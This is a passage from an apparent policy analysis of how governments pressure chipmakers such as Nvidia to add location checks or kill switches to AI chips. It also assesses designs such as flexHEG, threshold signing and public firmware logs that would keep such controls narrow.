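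By the definition of expansion used for the other vendors, Nvidia expanded the control in two ways. It made an optional function compulsory for a group of customers, and it gave a maintenance tool the official purpose of enforcing export controls. The purpose may have changed less than it seems, because Nvidia had been demonstrating the location feature before it announced the product, while lawmakers were demanding such a feature. If Nvidia built the tool partly to satisfy them, its first description of the tool omitted an important reason for building it.

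### Which of Nvidia's words still hold

| Nvidia's words | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| "No kill switches" (August 2025) | True as far as outsiders know |
| "No back doors" (August 2025) | True as far as outsiders know; Fleet Intelligence reports openly |
| "No spyware" (August 2025) | True if spyware means secret monitoring |
| Software "with the user's knowledge and consent" (August 2025) | Foreign neoclouds will know about the tool but cannot freely decline it |
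| No "hardware tracking technology" (December 2025) | True in the sense that the tracking is software, though it can draw on signatures from the chip |
| "Opt-in" (December 2025) | Ends for foreign neoclouds when the requirement takes effect |
| "Read-only" (December 2025) | No sign of a change |
| "Never will be" (August 2025) | Untested |

Nvidia's denials of backdoors and kill switches are hard to verify. Researchers can read the agent's source code, but it covers only the program on the server, not the chip's firmware or circuits. Attestation shows that a chip is running firmware that Nvidia approved. This helps Nvidia and an auditor trust the customer, but it doesn't let the customer verify Nvidia's denials. If Nvidia added a harmful function to the firmware, it would also update the reference values, and the chip would pass.

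Whether the tool counts as spyware depends partly on who the user is. The cloud company installed the agent, so it knows the agent is running. Its clients, who rent the chips, did not make that decision and may not know that measurements of their workloads go to Nvidia. The measurements reveal far less than a copy of a client's data would, but they could show when a client was running a large job.

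Nvidia's remarks about choice and consent have held up worst. It described its software as optional but never promised to keep it so, so strictly speaking it has not broken its word. But choice was central to its case that monitoring software is harmless while built-in controls are dangerous. A foreign neocloud's managers might reasonably have read the August post as an assurance that they could decide whether to run such software, but less than 16 months later they did not have that choice.

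Huang's testimony also affects how far customers can rely on the phrase "never will be." He was speaking about export policy in general and did not mention kill switches, and no head of a large American company would tell senators that it planned to disobey the law. But his statement does settle a question that Nvidia had left open in August 2025. If American law ever requires a control that Nvidia considers dangerous, the company will argue against it and then build it. Apple said much the same about local law when it explained its concessions in China, but Nvidia named one government whose policy it would follow, and its Chinese customers had been part of the audience for the original pledge.

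### A narrow measure or a warning

The episode can be read as a vendor behaving well. Smuggling is illegal, and Nvidia chose a mild way to fight it, a free program that reports on chips but cannot disable them. Nvidia published the program's source code and announced the requirement in a press release, so it avoided the concealment that makes function creep hard to detect. It also limited the requirement to the companies most likely to have Chinese users and left the chips unchanged. Software experts told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia could add location checks without weakening its products' security. On this view, Nvidia always objected to kill switches and hidden access, not to telling an auditor which country a chip is in.

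The speed of the change suggests a less comfortable reading. Nvidia announced the software as optional in December 2025 and made it compulsory for foreign neoclouds within twelve months, about half a year after its general release. Congress had not yet passed any law, and hearings about Nvidia's conduct were about to begin. In the earlier inequality, K, the cost of building the change, was close to zero because the tool already ran on more than 100,000 chips. F, the cost of refusing, had risen sharply as Congress grew angrier. Nvidia could also announce the change openly, as Apple did when it withdrew ADP in Britain, so it ran no risk of exposure.

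Both accounts fit the facts, and the first better describes what Fleet Intelligence does today. But the second is more useful for judging whether Nvidia could keep a future control narrow. Nvidia itself had emphasised the customer's choice as a limit, and it gave up that limit without a formal order. A pledge to refuse government demands would not have prevented this, because Nvidia presented the requirement as its own compliance policy. Apple's 2021 promise had the same gap, since it covered only changes that governments asked for.

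Nvidia's willingness to share location data under pressure is still weak evidence that it would also accept a kill switch. Going from reporting a chip's location to disabling the chip is a much larger step than making optional reporting compulsory. Nvidia would have to build something that it says does not exist, and risk the damage to security and sales that it described in 2025.

Foster's plans could be a harder test of Nvidia's promise. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips, and a check that the licence is valid before a chip can connect. A chip that needs permission to connect is close to one that somebody else can switch off. If Congress passed such a law, Nvidia could comply and still say that it had no kill switches only by arguing that a licence check its customers know about is not a kill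 switch.

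## What governments can do to a chipmaker that refuses

Foster's operating licence would be a new power, but the US government can already stop an American chipmaker from exporting its best products, and the Chinese government can bar those products from China. Refusing a demand could therefore hurt Nvidia far more than it hurt Apple in 2016, and Nvidia would have fewer ways to challenge the demand in court.

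### Export licences

American law forbids companies to send advanced AI chips to certain countries without a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Deliberate violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Taiwanese factories make Nvidia's leading chips, but the rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Nvidia can't avoid the rules by shipping from another country.

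A government that licenses chip exports can press a chipmaker to add a feature without ordering it to do so. If the US Commerce Department wants chips bound for a restricted country to report their location, it can grant licences only for chips that do, and a chipmaker that refuses to add the feature cannot legally sell its chips there. In 2016, by contrast, the FBI had to persuade a judge that the All Writs Act allowed her to make Apple write software.

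Officials can attach many conditions to an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American orders, and its shipments to China cannot exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. None of these conditions requires a new function in the chip, but BIS could require one in the same way.

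Nvidia would struggle to overturn such a condition in court. BIS issued the rule without first inviting public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual rulemaking procedures. The Act also exempts them from the general law under which companies challenge federal agencies. A chipmaker could still argue that a condition was unconstitutional or went beyond the agency's powers, but judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

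Outsiders may not learn what a licence requires, because the same Act keeps licensing information confidential by default. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a House committee used its own authority to release files showing that Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. A condition requiring a new chip function might also stay secret until someone released the licence or found the function.

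### A share of sales, and of companies

The Trump administration has also used licences to raise money. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 but later relented. Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Huang told House committees in December 2026 that Trump first asked for a 50 percent share for the more powerful H200. Huang suggested 15 percent, and accepted when Trump settled on 25. He said Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted the same share from its newer Blackwell chips.

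The H20 payments had a doubtful legal basis. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act forbids charging a fee for considering a licence application. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee and a critic of the arrangement, says Nvidia's own general counsel considered the payments illegal (EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026)). If he is right, Nvidia agreed to the payments despite its chief lawyer's view that the government had no right to set those terms.

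The law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains how the government collects its share of H200 sales through an import tariff. Because the licence requires an American laboratory to test the chips, Nvidia has to bring them into the United States on the way to China. On arrival they incur a 25 percent tariff, from which chips for American data centres are exempt. The importer can't reclaim the tariff when the chips leave again. On a chip with a declared value of $30,000, the government would receive $7,500. The testing requirement and the tariff each look ordinary, but together they produce a payment that the government might not have been able to demand directly. Officials could combine rules in the same way to obtain a chip feature that no law requires.

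Huang does appear to set some limits on how the government makes a demand, though not on what it can ask for. BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) reports that he called that demand unusual and said Nvidia would comply with a rule that came through proper procedures and applied to the whole industry.

The government has also taken shares in a chipmaker. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Two weeks later Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of about 10 percent for $8.9bn, most of it from grants the government had already awarded. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, but the deal showed that the government could renegotiate support it had already promised. Nvidia has no comparable need for public money,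 but Trump told the *New York Post* in December 2026 that he had thought about taking a stake in it too, saying "maybe I should do it."

A government that shares in the revenue also has a reason to protect sales. If Chinese customers stopped buying H200s because they feared a kill switch, the US Treasury would lose a quarter of the value of each cancelled order. This gives Nvidia an argument against intrusive controls, though it would probably have little effect in a serious security crisis.

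### The remote access rule

Chinese companies can use AI chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Washington had already restricted sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies in November 2023, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters in May 2026. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, extended the controls to renting. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

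According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure in American export rules. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there.

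The rule also applies to chips that companies bought before it existed. For example, a Malaysian company that bought 2,000 H200s and rented them only to local customers may need a licence for the change of use if it now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about these earlier arrangements could be challenged.

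The US government thus widened its control over chips that others already owned, without a signed update or any help from Nvidia. A refusal pledge could not have prevented this. But to enforce the rule, BIS needs to know who is renting a chip, and the location checks in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence cannot show that, so officials have a reason to ask chipmakers for information about users next.

### Huang's return as chief executive

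In November 2026 American officials also helped decide who would run Nvidia. Huang had lost his job after admitting to an affair with a Chinese businesswoman whom some suspected of spying. The Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her, and the attorney general said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Nvidia's board first rejected his offer to return, then reinstated him on 23 November.

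Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement and took credit for it. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that officials had spent the weekend planning and had given the company assurances. Nvidia said the decision was unanimous and followed discussions with Huang about his candour, but acknowledged that the board had received input from "senior levels" of the government. The board had relied on that input when it concluded that his return posed no national security risk.

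There is no evidence that Huang promised anything in return. The board also had commercial reasons to want him back, and Nvidia's shares opened 33 percent higher on the news. Still, he runs the company partly because of a president who can grant or refuse its export licences, which makes it harder for customers to trust that he would defy that president. Before he testified to the House committees, the White House Counsel's Office sent his lawyers guidance urging him to be "thoughtful" about what he disclosed. His lawyer said the guidance was not an instruction to withhold information.

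### What Beijing can do

China can keep Nvidia's chips out of its own market, though it cannot stop Nvidia from selling elsewhere. It has done this mainly by pressuring buyers and checking shipments at the border. After the H20 summons in July 2025, officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. In September, the internet regulator reportedly told the largest technology companies to stop ordering another model that Nvidia had designed for China. The *Financial Times* reported in October that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips.

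These measures leave the vendor little to appeal against, because a Chinese company that follows advice not to buy a chip has simply chosen another supplier. They can also change quickly. In January 2026, as Washington was opening the way for the H200, Chinese customs officers reportedly received instructions not to admit it, though Beijing later allowed some purchases. BigGo Finance reports that H200 sales have been minimal despite the American licences, because both governments control the flow.

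Huang estimated that the Chinese market Nvidia had left behind was worth about $100bn a year. He was a seller defending the deal with Trump, but even a fraction of that amount would be a large loss. Nvidia could lose these sales if it added a location check that satisfied Washington, because the check would confirm the Chinese regulator's suspicions. Without the check, the chips could become illegal to export if Congress required one. Apple never faced such a direct conflict over the iPhone, because the FBI did not need iPhones in China to have the function it wanted.

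### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Foster promoted, would make location checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Huizenga, Foster and others introduced a version in the House. In June 2026, Huizenga proposed adding a revised text to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

The June text requires exported data-centre chips to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a way to verify whether somebody has illegally diverted them to a country such as China. Commerce would choose from several kinds:

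- audits or inventories at the site where the chips are supposed to be
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another trusted one, that it still controls all its chips
- location pings, which time a chip's replies to a trusted server
- other methods that give significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips

The text lets Commerce vary the requirements by region and by company, so an American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia might comply by accounting for its chips on paper, while a lesser-known Malaysian company might have to accept pings. If Commerce relied on audits, the law would put no new control in the chip for Nvidia to widen later. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that companies could easily cheat periodic audits, because they could prepare if they knew when inspectors were coming. Random audits would fix this without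 changing the chip.

If the text became law at the end of 2026, Commerce would have to report its recommendations by late July 2027, propose rules by late September and issue final ones by the end of the year. It would then assess possible improvements by the end of 2028 and in each of the next three years. Commerce could require new mechanisms up to two years after each assessment, so the last could come in 2033. A customer buying a chip in 2027 would therefore not know what the next model would have to contain.

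### The arguments over location checks

Supporters of chip location verification say there is more smuggling than BIS can control with its present staff. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* investigation that found $1bn of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. It also reports estimates by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, that the firmware update might cost less than $1m and that pings would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5m to $12.5m a year, a small fraction of the value of the smuggled chips.

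In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated. They also warned that the bill might cost too much and fail to achieve its goals. Critics also say that foreign governments might distrust tracked chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei.

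The cost argument looks weak if the think tank's estimates are roughly right, though they come from researchers who favour the idea. The worry about foreign customers is more serious because Nvidia cannot remove it with better engineering. Even if a location check is harmless, a customer in Brazil or Indonesia has to consider what Washington might require next.

### How the text changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) is a marked-up version from July 2025 that can be compared with the June 2026 text.

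| Subject | 2025 drafts | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| First deadline | 180 days, then one year | One year |
| What the mechanism verifies | The chip's location | Whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip |
| Purposes of later mechanisms | Included any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary considered appropriate | Mainly export compliance, smuggling and US technology leadership |
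| Methods to study for later use | Included checking workloads and altering how illicitly acquired chips function | Omits both, but keeps "any other method" against unauthorised use |
| Adopting later mechanisms | The Secretary must require those judged appropriate | The Secretary may require them |
| Who must supply records | Holders of export licences or other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chips |

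The change to the listed purposes has the most effect on how far the controls could expand. Under the 2025 wording, the Secretary of Commerce could have looked for chip functions that served almost any foreign policy aim, even one far removed from smuggling. The studies of workloads and of ways to alter a chip's function would have moved the law closer to surveillance and kill switches.

The newer text goes further on records, however, because it lets Commerce keep a register of every exported chip's location and current user. Commerce can demand information for the register from the chip's designer, even if another company holds the licence. Rehman, who has no legal training, assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines. That is plausible, and the industry may also have helped narrow the purposes. If so, chipmakers have had some success bargaining over a control before it becomes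 law.

### What the clause on kill switches would prevent

Both versions contain a clause about kill switches and geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside an approved area. Under the June text, nothing in the section may be "construed to direct" the Secretary to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's function in these ways, or a location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

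This protects chipmakers less than a ban would. The clause prevents officials from claiming that the Chip Security Act requires a kill switch, but it does not forbid them to require one under another law. It also leaves the Secretary's other enforcement powers intact, including those under the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce could therefore try to make a shutdown function a condition of an export licence. Nvidia could argue that Congress disapproved of kill switches, and the bill's history would support this, but a judge might well find that the wording left the question open.

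The cybersecurity protection has also become slightly weaker. The 2025 draft covered mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and the 2026 text covers only those that would "meaningfully undermine" it. Commerce and Nvidia might disagree about whether a new remote function met that standard.

A later Congress could repeal the clause, because under American constitutional law one Congress cannot prevent the next from changing an ordinary statute. The annual defence bill would give lawmakers a regular opportunity to repeal it. The clause would still have some political value, because a member who wanted a kill switch would have to argue openly for dropping a limit that colleagues had recently accepted. Chipmakers could also organise more easily against a public amendment than against a private licence condition. But the clause lacks what made Parliament's check on the English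 Crown effective, because Congress, the body it is supposed to restrain, can repeal it alone.

The Act's fate was still undecided in early December 2026. Lawmakers had moved in July to add three export-control measures, including this one, to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November negotiators were still discussing whether to include the Chip Security Act. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, whose committee heard testimony from Huang that day, signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China (Political Wire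 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His support made it more likely that some chip measures would pass, but did not settle which ones.

### The Pentagon's action against Anthropic

A dispute over software gives some idea of how far an American administration will go against a domestic technology company that refuses its demands. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let the military use its Claude AI models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry. In late February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might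 sabotage military systems.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law while it considered the case. These provisional rulings protected Anthropic from some of the government's measures but not all.

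The Pentagon was Anthropic's customer, and the two disagreed about the terms of their contract. The Pentagon knew what limits Anthropic wanted and could buy from a competitor if it disliked them. With a device-level control, the government asks a vendor to change products that belong to other people, who take no part in the negotiation and may never hear of it. The Pentagon therefore had a better claim to set its own terms than a government has to alter other people's chips. Its claim to punish Anthropic beyond ending the contract was much weaker.

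Hegseth and Trump publicly attacked the company when they announced their measures against it, which gave Judge Lin evidence of retaliation. An official who wanted to punish Nvidia could instead delay its licences without explanation. Nvidia would struggle to prove that the delay was retaliation for its refusal, even though the delay might cost it more than losing a Pentagon contract.

### A chipmaker in Apple's position

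In 2016 Apple sold phones to hundreds of millions of people and did not need American export licences to sell them. The government had to rely on a statute that may not have covered its demand, and judges rejected its argument. Apple also had much public support, and many Americans owned the kind of phone in dispute.

Nvidia sells mainly to a few very large companies. Two direct customers accounted for 39 percent of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Large buyers can test products and bargain over contracts in ways that an iPhone owner cannot. But many of them depend on the US government for contracts or permits, so officials can put pressure on Nvidia through its customers. A chipmaker fighting an export control could also expect little of the domestic opposition that seems to have defeated India's order to preload a state app. The June text of the Chip Security Act would not apply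 its requirements to chips in the United States, so it would most directly affect foreigners, and ordinary voters would have less reason to take an interest.

Nvidia has some advantages that Apple lacked. American AI companies depend on its chips, and a large part of the stock market depends on its success. Trump justified Huang's return partly by the needs of the American economy. A president who cut off Nvidia's exports would hurt many American investors and might drive foreign customers to Chinese suppliers, although Washington wants the world to use American technology. Foreign customers' fear of US control therefore gives Nvidia an argument that officials take seriously, particularly before they commit to a measure.

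Scarce supply also protects Nvidia, but mainly from Beijing. While customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can deliver, it can sell them much of what China turns away, so losing the Chinese market costs it less than the headline figure. The shortage protects Nvidia less from Washington, which can restrict its sales to many countries at once and could leave it with chips that only American customers may buy.

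## Ways to bind a chipmaker to narrow controls

A chipmaker under this much pressure could make its promises more believable by designing its chips and their updates so that it cannot widen a control, or at least cannot do so alone or in secret. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a detailed plan of this kind for AI chips. Its designers mainly wanted to stop chip owners from breaking rules about AI, but they also had to consider who could change those rules, which largely determines whether a control stays narrow.

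### The flexHEG proposal

The idea builds on two papers from January 2024 that described chips that need a regularly renewed, signed licence to keep working. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers. The research organisation RAND published a paper by Kulp and colleagues on hardware that might exempt chips from export controls.

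*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) then set out a more general design. It developed a concept from David Dalrymple, who worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. The agency commissioned the full version, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduced in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

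A flexHEG would enclose the AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, the guarantee processor. This processor would monitor the data and instructions passing between the chip and the outside world, and could sign statements about them. It could confirm, for example, that a company trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules by blocking work that breaks them. If someone tried to open the case, sensors would trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and, optionally, destroys the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers would keep that circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

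The rules are firmware, so a signed update can change them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the procedure. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the new file and installs the file only if at least k of n approved signers have validly signed it. An update can also change the list of signers or the number required.

An owner might ignore an update that imposes a new restriction. To prevent this, each version of the firmware could expire after, say, three months, and the chip would then stop working until the owner installed a current version. Chips could also need a licence that expires in the same way. The issuer could then disable a chip by not renewing its licence, without sending any command. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a licence for general use is "effectively a remote off-switch". They consider it the only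 reliable kind, because an owner can block a shutdown signal but cannot forge a renewal.

The designers leave open who should hold the signing keys, with options ranging from the chip's owner to "a quorum of states". *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats this choice as fundamental because whoever holds the key that signs the licences is in effect the governing authority.

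In a talk, Dalrymple, known as Davidad, set stricter conditions. The hardware should never help an authority spy on the owner covertly, whatever updates come later. It should restrict the owner only under publicly disclosed policies, and some updates should permanently narrow what later ones can do. This last condition would be close to a refusal pledge that the chip itself enforces. *flexHEG*, which he co-wrote, concluded that the condition was probably infeasible in early versions, and added that people with the power to set the rules might not choose to limit themselves anyway.

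### Leaving the capability out of the chip

Nvidia says it has taken the simplest course, which is never to build the dangerous control. If a control needs new circuits, Nvidia, like Schelling's bank clerk, cannot comply with a demand to add it to chips already sold, whatever a government threatens.

But a shutdown function may not need new circuits. Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write firmware for existing AI chips that makes them stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator reauthorises them from time to time. A skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it, for instance by disturbing the chip's voltage as it checks a signature. That weakness would matter to a government trying to stop smugglers, but it would do little to protect an ordinary data centre from a shutdown, because its managers would be unlikely to attack their own hardware.

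A vendor's power to sign new firmware is a better guide to future controls than the absence of a kill switch today. A chipmaker could give up that power too, but then it could not repair security flaws. Leaving out a control also means losing any benefit it might have.

### Rules that nobody can change

A vendor can instead build the control and then make its rules permanent. Apple has done this with its system for recovering customers' saved passwords. The system keeps the recovery keys in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant computers for storing keys. The modules destroy a customer's record after ten failed attempts to open it. Apple says it has destroyed the access cards needed to change the modules' firmware, and that any attempt to alter the firmware makes the modules delete their private key. If a court ordered Apple to allow unlimited guesses, as the FBI wanted in San Bernardino,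 Apple could not reprogram these modules to comply.

Schneier (2016) notes in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault* that to get around this and give governments access, Apple would have to replace the modules with new ones that also accepted a signed message from Apple or an authority. A Lawfare contributor, who disagreed with Schneier's group about whether the system amounted to a backdoor, noted that destroying the cards, as Apple did, only stops Apple from changing the system. The private key still exists inside the modules, and anyone who extracted it could guess passcodes without limit.

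Permanent rules would protect the owner of an AI chip somewhat better than they protect Apple's customers, because a chipmaker cannot secretly replace hardware in someone else's data centre. Apple owns its modules and could replace them without telling anyone.

Deciding what the permanent rules should say is much harder. Petrie and colleagues explain that engineers would need a formal language for rules, precise definitions in that language of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch", and a bottom layer of firmware that is correct from the start because nobody can ever update it. For example, a ban on reporting the chip's location is hard to specify because a chip that returns a prompt signed reply to a known server reveals roughly how far away it is, even if the reply contains no location. To enforce the ban strictly, the chip would have to delay its replies or stop answering.

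A more modest version fixes only a minimum, a "baseline ruleset" under which small groups of chips could always run any computation, even after a licence expired. The designers compare this to a bill of rights. The ruleset would limit the damage from a hostile update, but a company training a large model would still depend on whoever signs the rules. A more generous minimum would protect more users but leave less for the rules to control.

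### Threshold signing across countries

With threshold signing, the rules can still change, but no single party can change them. Apple's two-jurisdiction rule for its hash list was similar, although Apple alone signed the software that applied it. For a chip, the signers might be the manufacturer, a large customer, a standards body and public-interest groups in different countries.

Requiring signatures from several signers could make it much harder for a government to force through a harmful update. As an example with invented figures, if the government has a 20 percent chance of coercing any given signer and the chip needs only one designated signer's signature, the protection fails 20 percent of the time. If the chip instead needs signatures from four of five signers, and pressure on one has no effect on the others, the government must coerce either exactly four (probability 5 × 0.2⁴ ×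 0.8) or all five (probability 0.2⁵), which gives a total probability of about 0.7 percent.

The result depends heavily on the signers' independence. If three of the five are in one country and would all give in together, a government that coerces that group needs only one of the other two to reach the required four signatures. With a 20 percent chance of coercing the group and the same chance for each remaining signer, its chance of getting at least one of the other two is 1 − 0.8², or 36 percent. The protection therefore fails 0.2 × 0.36, or 7.2 percent, of the time, about ten times the failure rate with independent signers.

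A signature threshold need not make legitimate updates harder to pass. If each of five signers independently approves a legitimate update 90 percent of the time, at least four will approve it 92 percent of the time. This is slightly better than relying on one signer, because one of the five can refuse without blocking the update. Requiring all five signatures would cut the figure to 59 percent.

| Signatures needed | Harmful update passes, independent signers | Harmful update passes, three signers fall together | Legitimate update passes |
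|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 20% | Not applicable | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 20% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 7.2% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 0.8% | 59% |

If approval requires three of five signers, a country that controls three needs nobody else, and the arrangement is no safer than a single signer. A company could still advertise it as international oversight. Where the signers' staff live, who funds them and which courts can punish them matter more than their nominal addresses. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect that a state with several votes held by separate representatives would have an incentive to make them vote together.

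The illustration also assumes that signers recognise a harmful update. If they mistake it for a routine one, it passes 92 percent of the time, as routine updates do. Crypto AG's owners wanted weaknesses that would look like mistakes, and a signer who checks only a summary of the changes would not find such a weakness.

A government could also coerce signers into refusing to sign. If firmware expires and renewal needs four of five signatures, the government can shut down every chip by making two signers withhold theirs. If the chance of coercing each signer is again 20 percent, it has a 26 percent chance of coercing at least two of the five, which makes this scheme more vulnerable to a shutdown demand than a single signer.

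Aarne and Petrie recognise the problem and suggest making existing firmware easier to extend than to change. If any one signer could grant an extension, a government would have to coerce all five to shut the chips down, which under the same assumptions happens 0.03 percent of the time. But a single signer could then publicly agree to a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own country's chips. Requiring a majority for extensions would reduce that risk but make a shutdown easier.

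### Updates that the owner can refuse

A chipmaker could also design its chips so that firmware does not expire and nothing installs without the owner's approval. Neither the vendor nor a foreign government could then remotely impose a new restriction on a chip already sold.

According to Petrie and Aarne, voluntary updates are enough for a chip that only verifies claims, because the chip's signed statement shows which version of the rules it is running. A regulator who wants everyone on the latest version can see who has not installed it. Petrie and colleagues think that a flexHEG that verifies claims, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to achieve the spirit of Dalrymple's original conditions.

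Even if a new control requires the owner's consent, a government or vendor can pressure the owner to agree. Nvidia did not have to install Fleet Intelligence on servers without their owners' consent, since it could announce that foreign neoclouds would have to use it. A vendor can also combine a security fix with a new control in one file, so that an owner who refuses the control stays exposed to hackers. Publishing the two as separate files would help, provided the vendor kept supporting chips with the old rules.

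Giving owners a veto over updates also defeats the purpose of a control meant to restrain them. A smuggler will not approve an update that disables smuggled chips. Dalrymple wants governments to be able to prevent certain computations regardless of what the owner does, which is incompatible with such a veto.

### Public firmware and Private Cloud Compute

The other arrangements are much weaker if a vendor can install special firmware on one customer's chips without anyone noticing. Publishing the firmware makes that harder. If its source code is open and its builds are reproducible, anyone can compile the code and get the exact file the vendor signed. A public log that nobody can edit afterwards records every version.

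Apple has run a partly similar system, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software image of every version its servers run and lists it in an append-only log. A phone sends a request only if the server proves by attestation that it is running software listed in the log. Willison (2024) quotes Apple calling this "an enforceable guarantee". Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also states that an attacker should not be able to single out particular users.

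In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the transparency requirement covers everything from firmware to applications, and Apple keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak customers' data, the attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so no single vendor could falsify it. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

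Apple's precedent shows that a large company can publish its server software and still run a commercial service, including on Nvidia's chips, but it is an incomplete model for a chipmaker. Apple releases source code only for what it calls "key" components, so outsiders have to study much of the system as compiled files. Apple also remains the only party that can approve the software. The phone that checks the log runs an operating system that Apple signs, so Apple could remove the check with an update, although an update to every iPhone would be difficult to hide.

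A public log of software can fail when the target device is offline or somebody controls its connection. Computer scientist Bryan Ford discussed this problem during the San Bernardino dispute, in *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency* (2016). The FBI could have loaded special software onto the phone and kept it offline, so that the phone never checked the software against the log. Ford proposed that a device should refuse any update not signed by a minimum number of independent witnesses in different countries. His method would combine hundreds or thousands of signatures into one that a device can check quickly.

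Ford's witnesses confirm that they have seen the file but do not vouch for its contents. Suppose a government makes a chipmaker prepare a special version of firmware 11.2 for one data centre in Brazil. The chipmaker could not install the file without revealing it to the witnesses, who would see two different files with the same version number, or an extra version that almost nobody receives, and could alert researchers.

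Making firmware public doesn't stop a government that acts openly. A log would have recorded the AirDrop limit in China without preventing it, and Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement in a press release. A log also can't show whether a chip's circuits match the published design, because checking that requires taking chips apart.

### Bonds and contract penalties

A chipmaker could also put money at stake, like the house buyer in Schelling's example. It might promise its largest customers a fixed payment if it signs firmware that disables chips remotely, and deposit the money with a bank in another country. A public firmware log would give both sides evidence of a breach.

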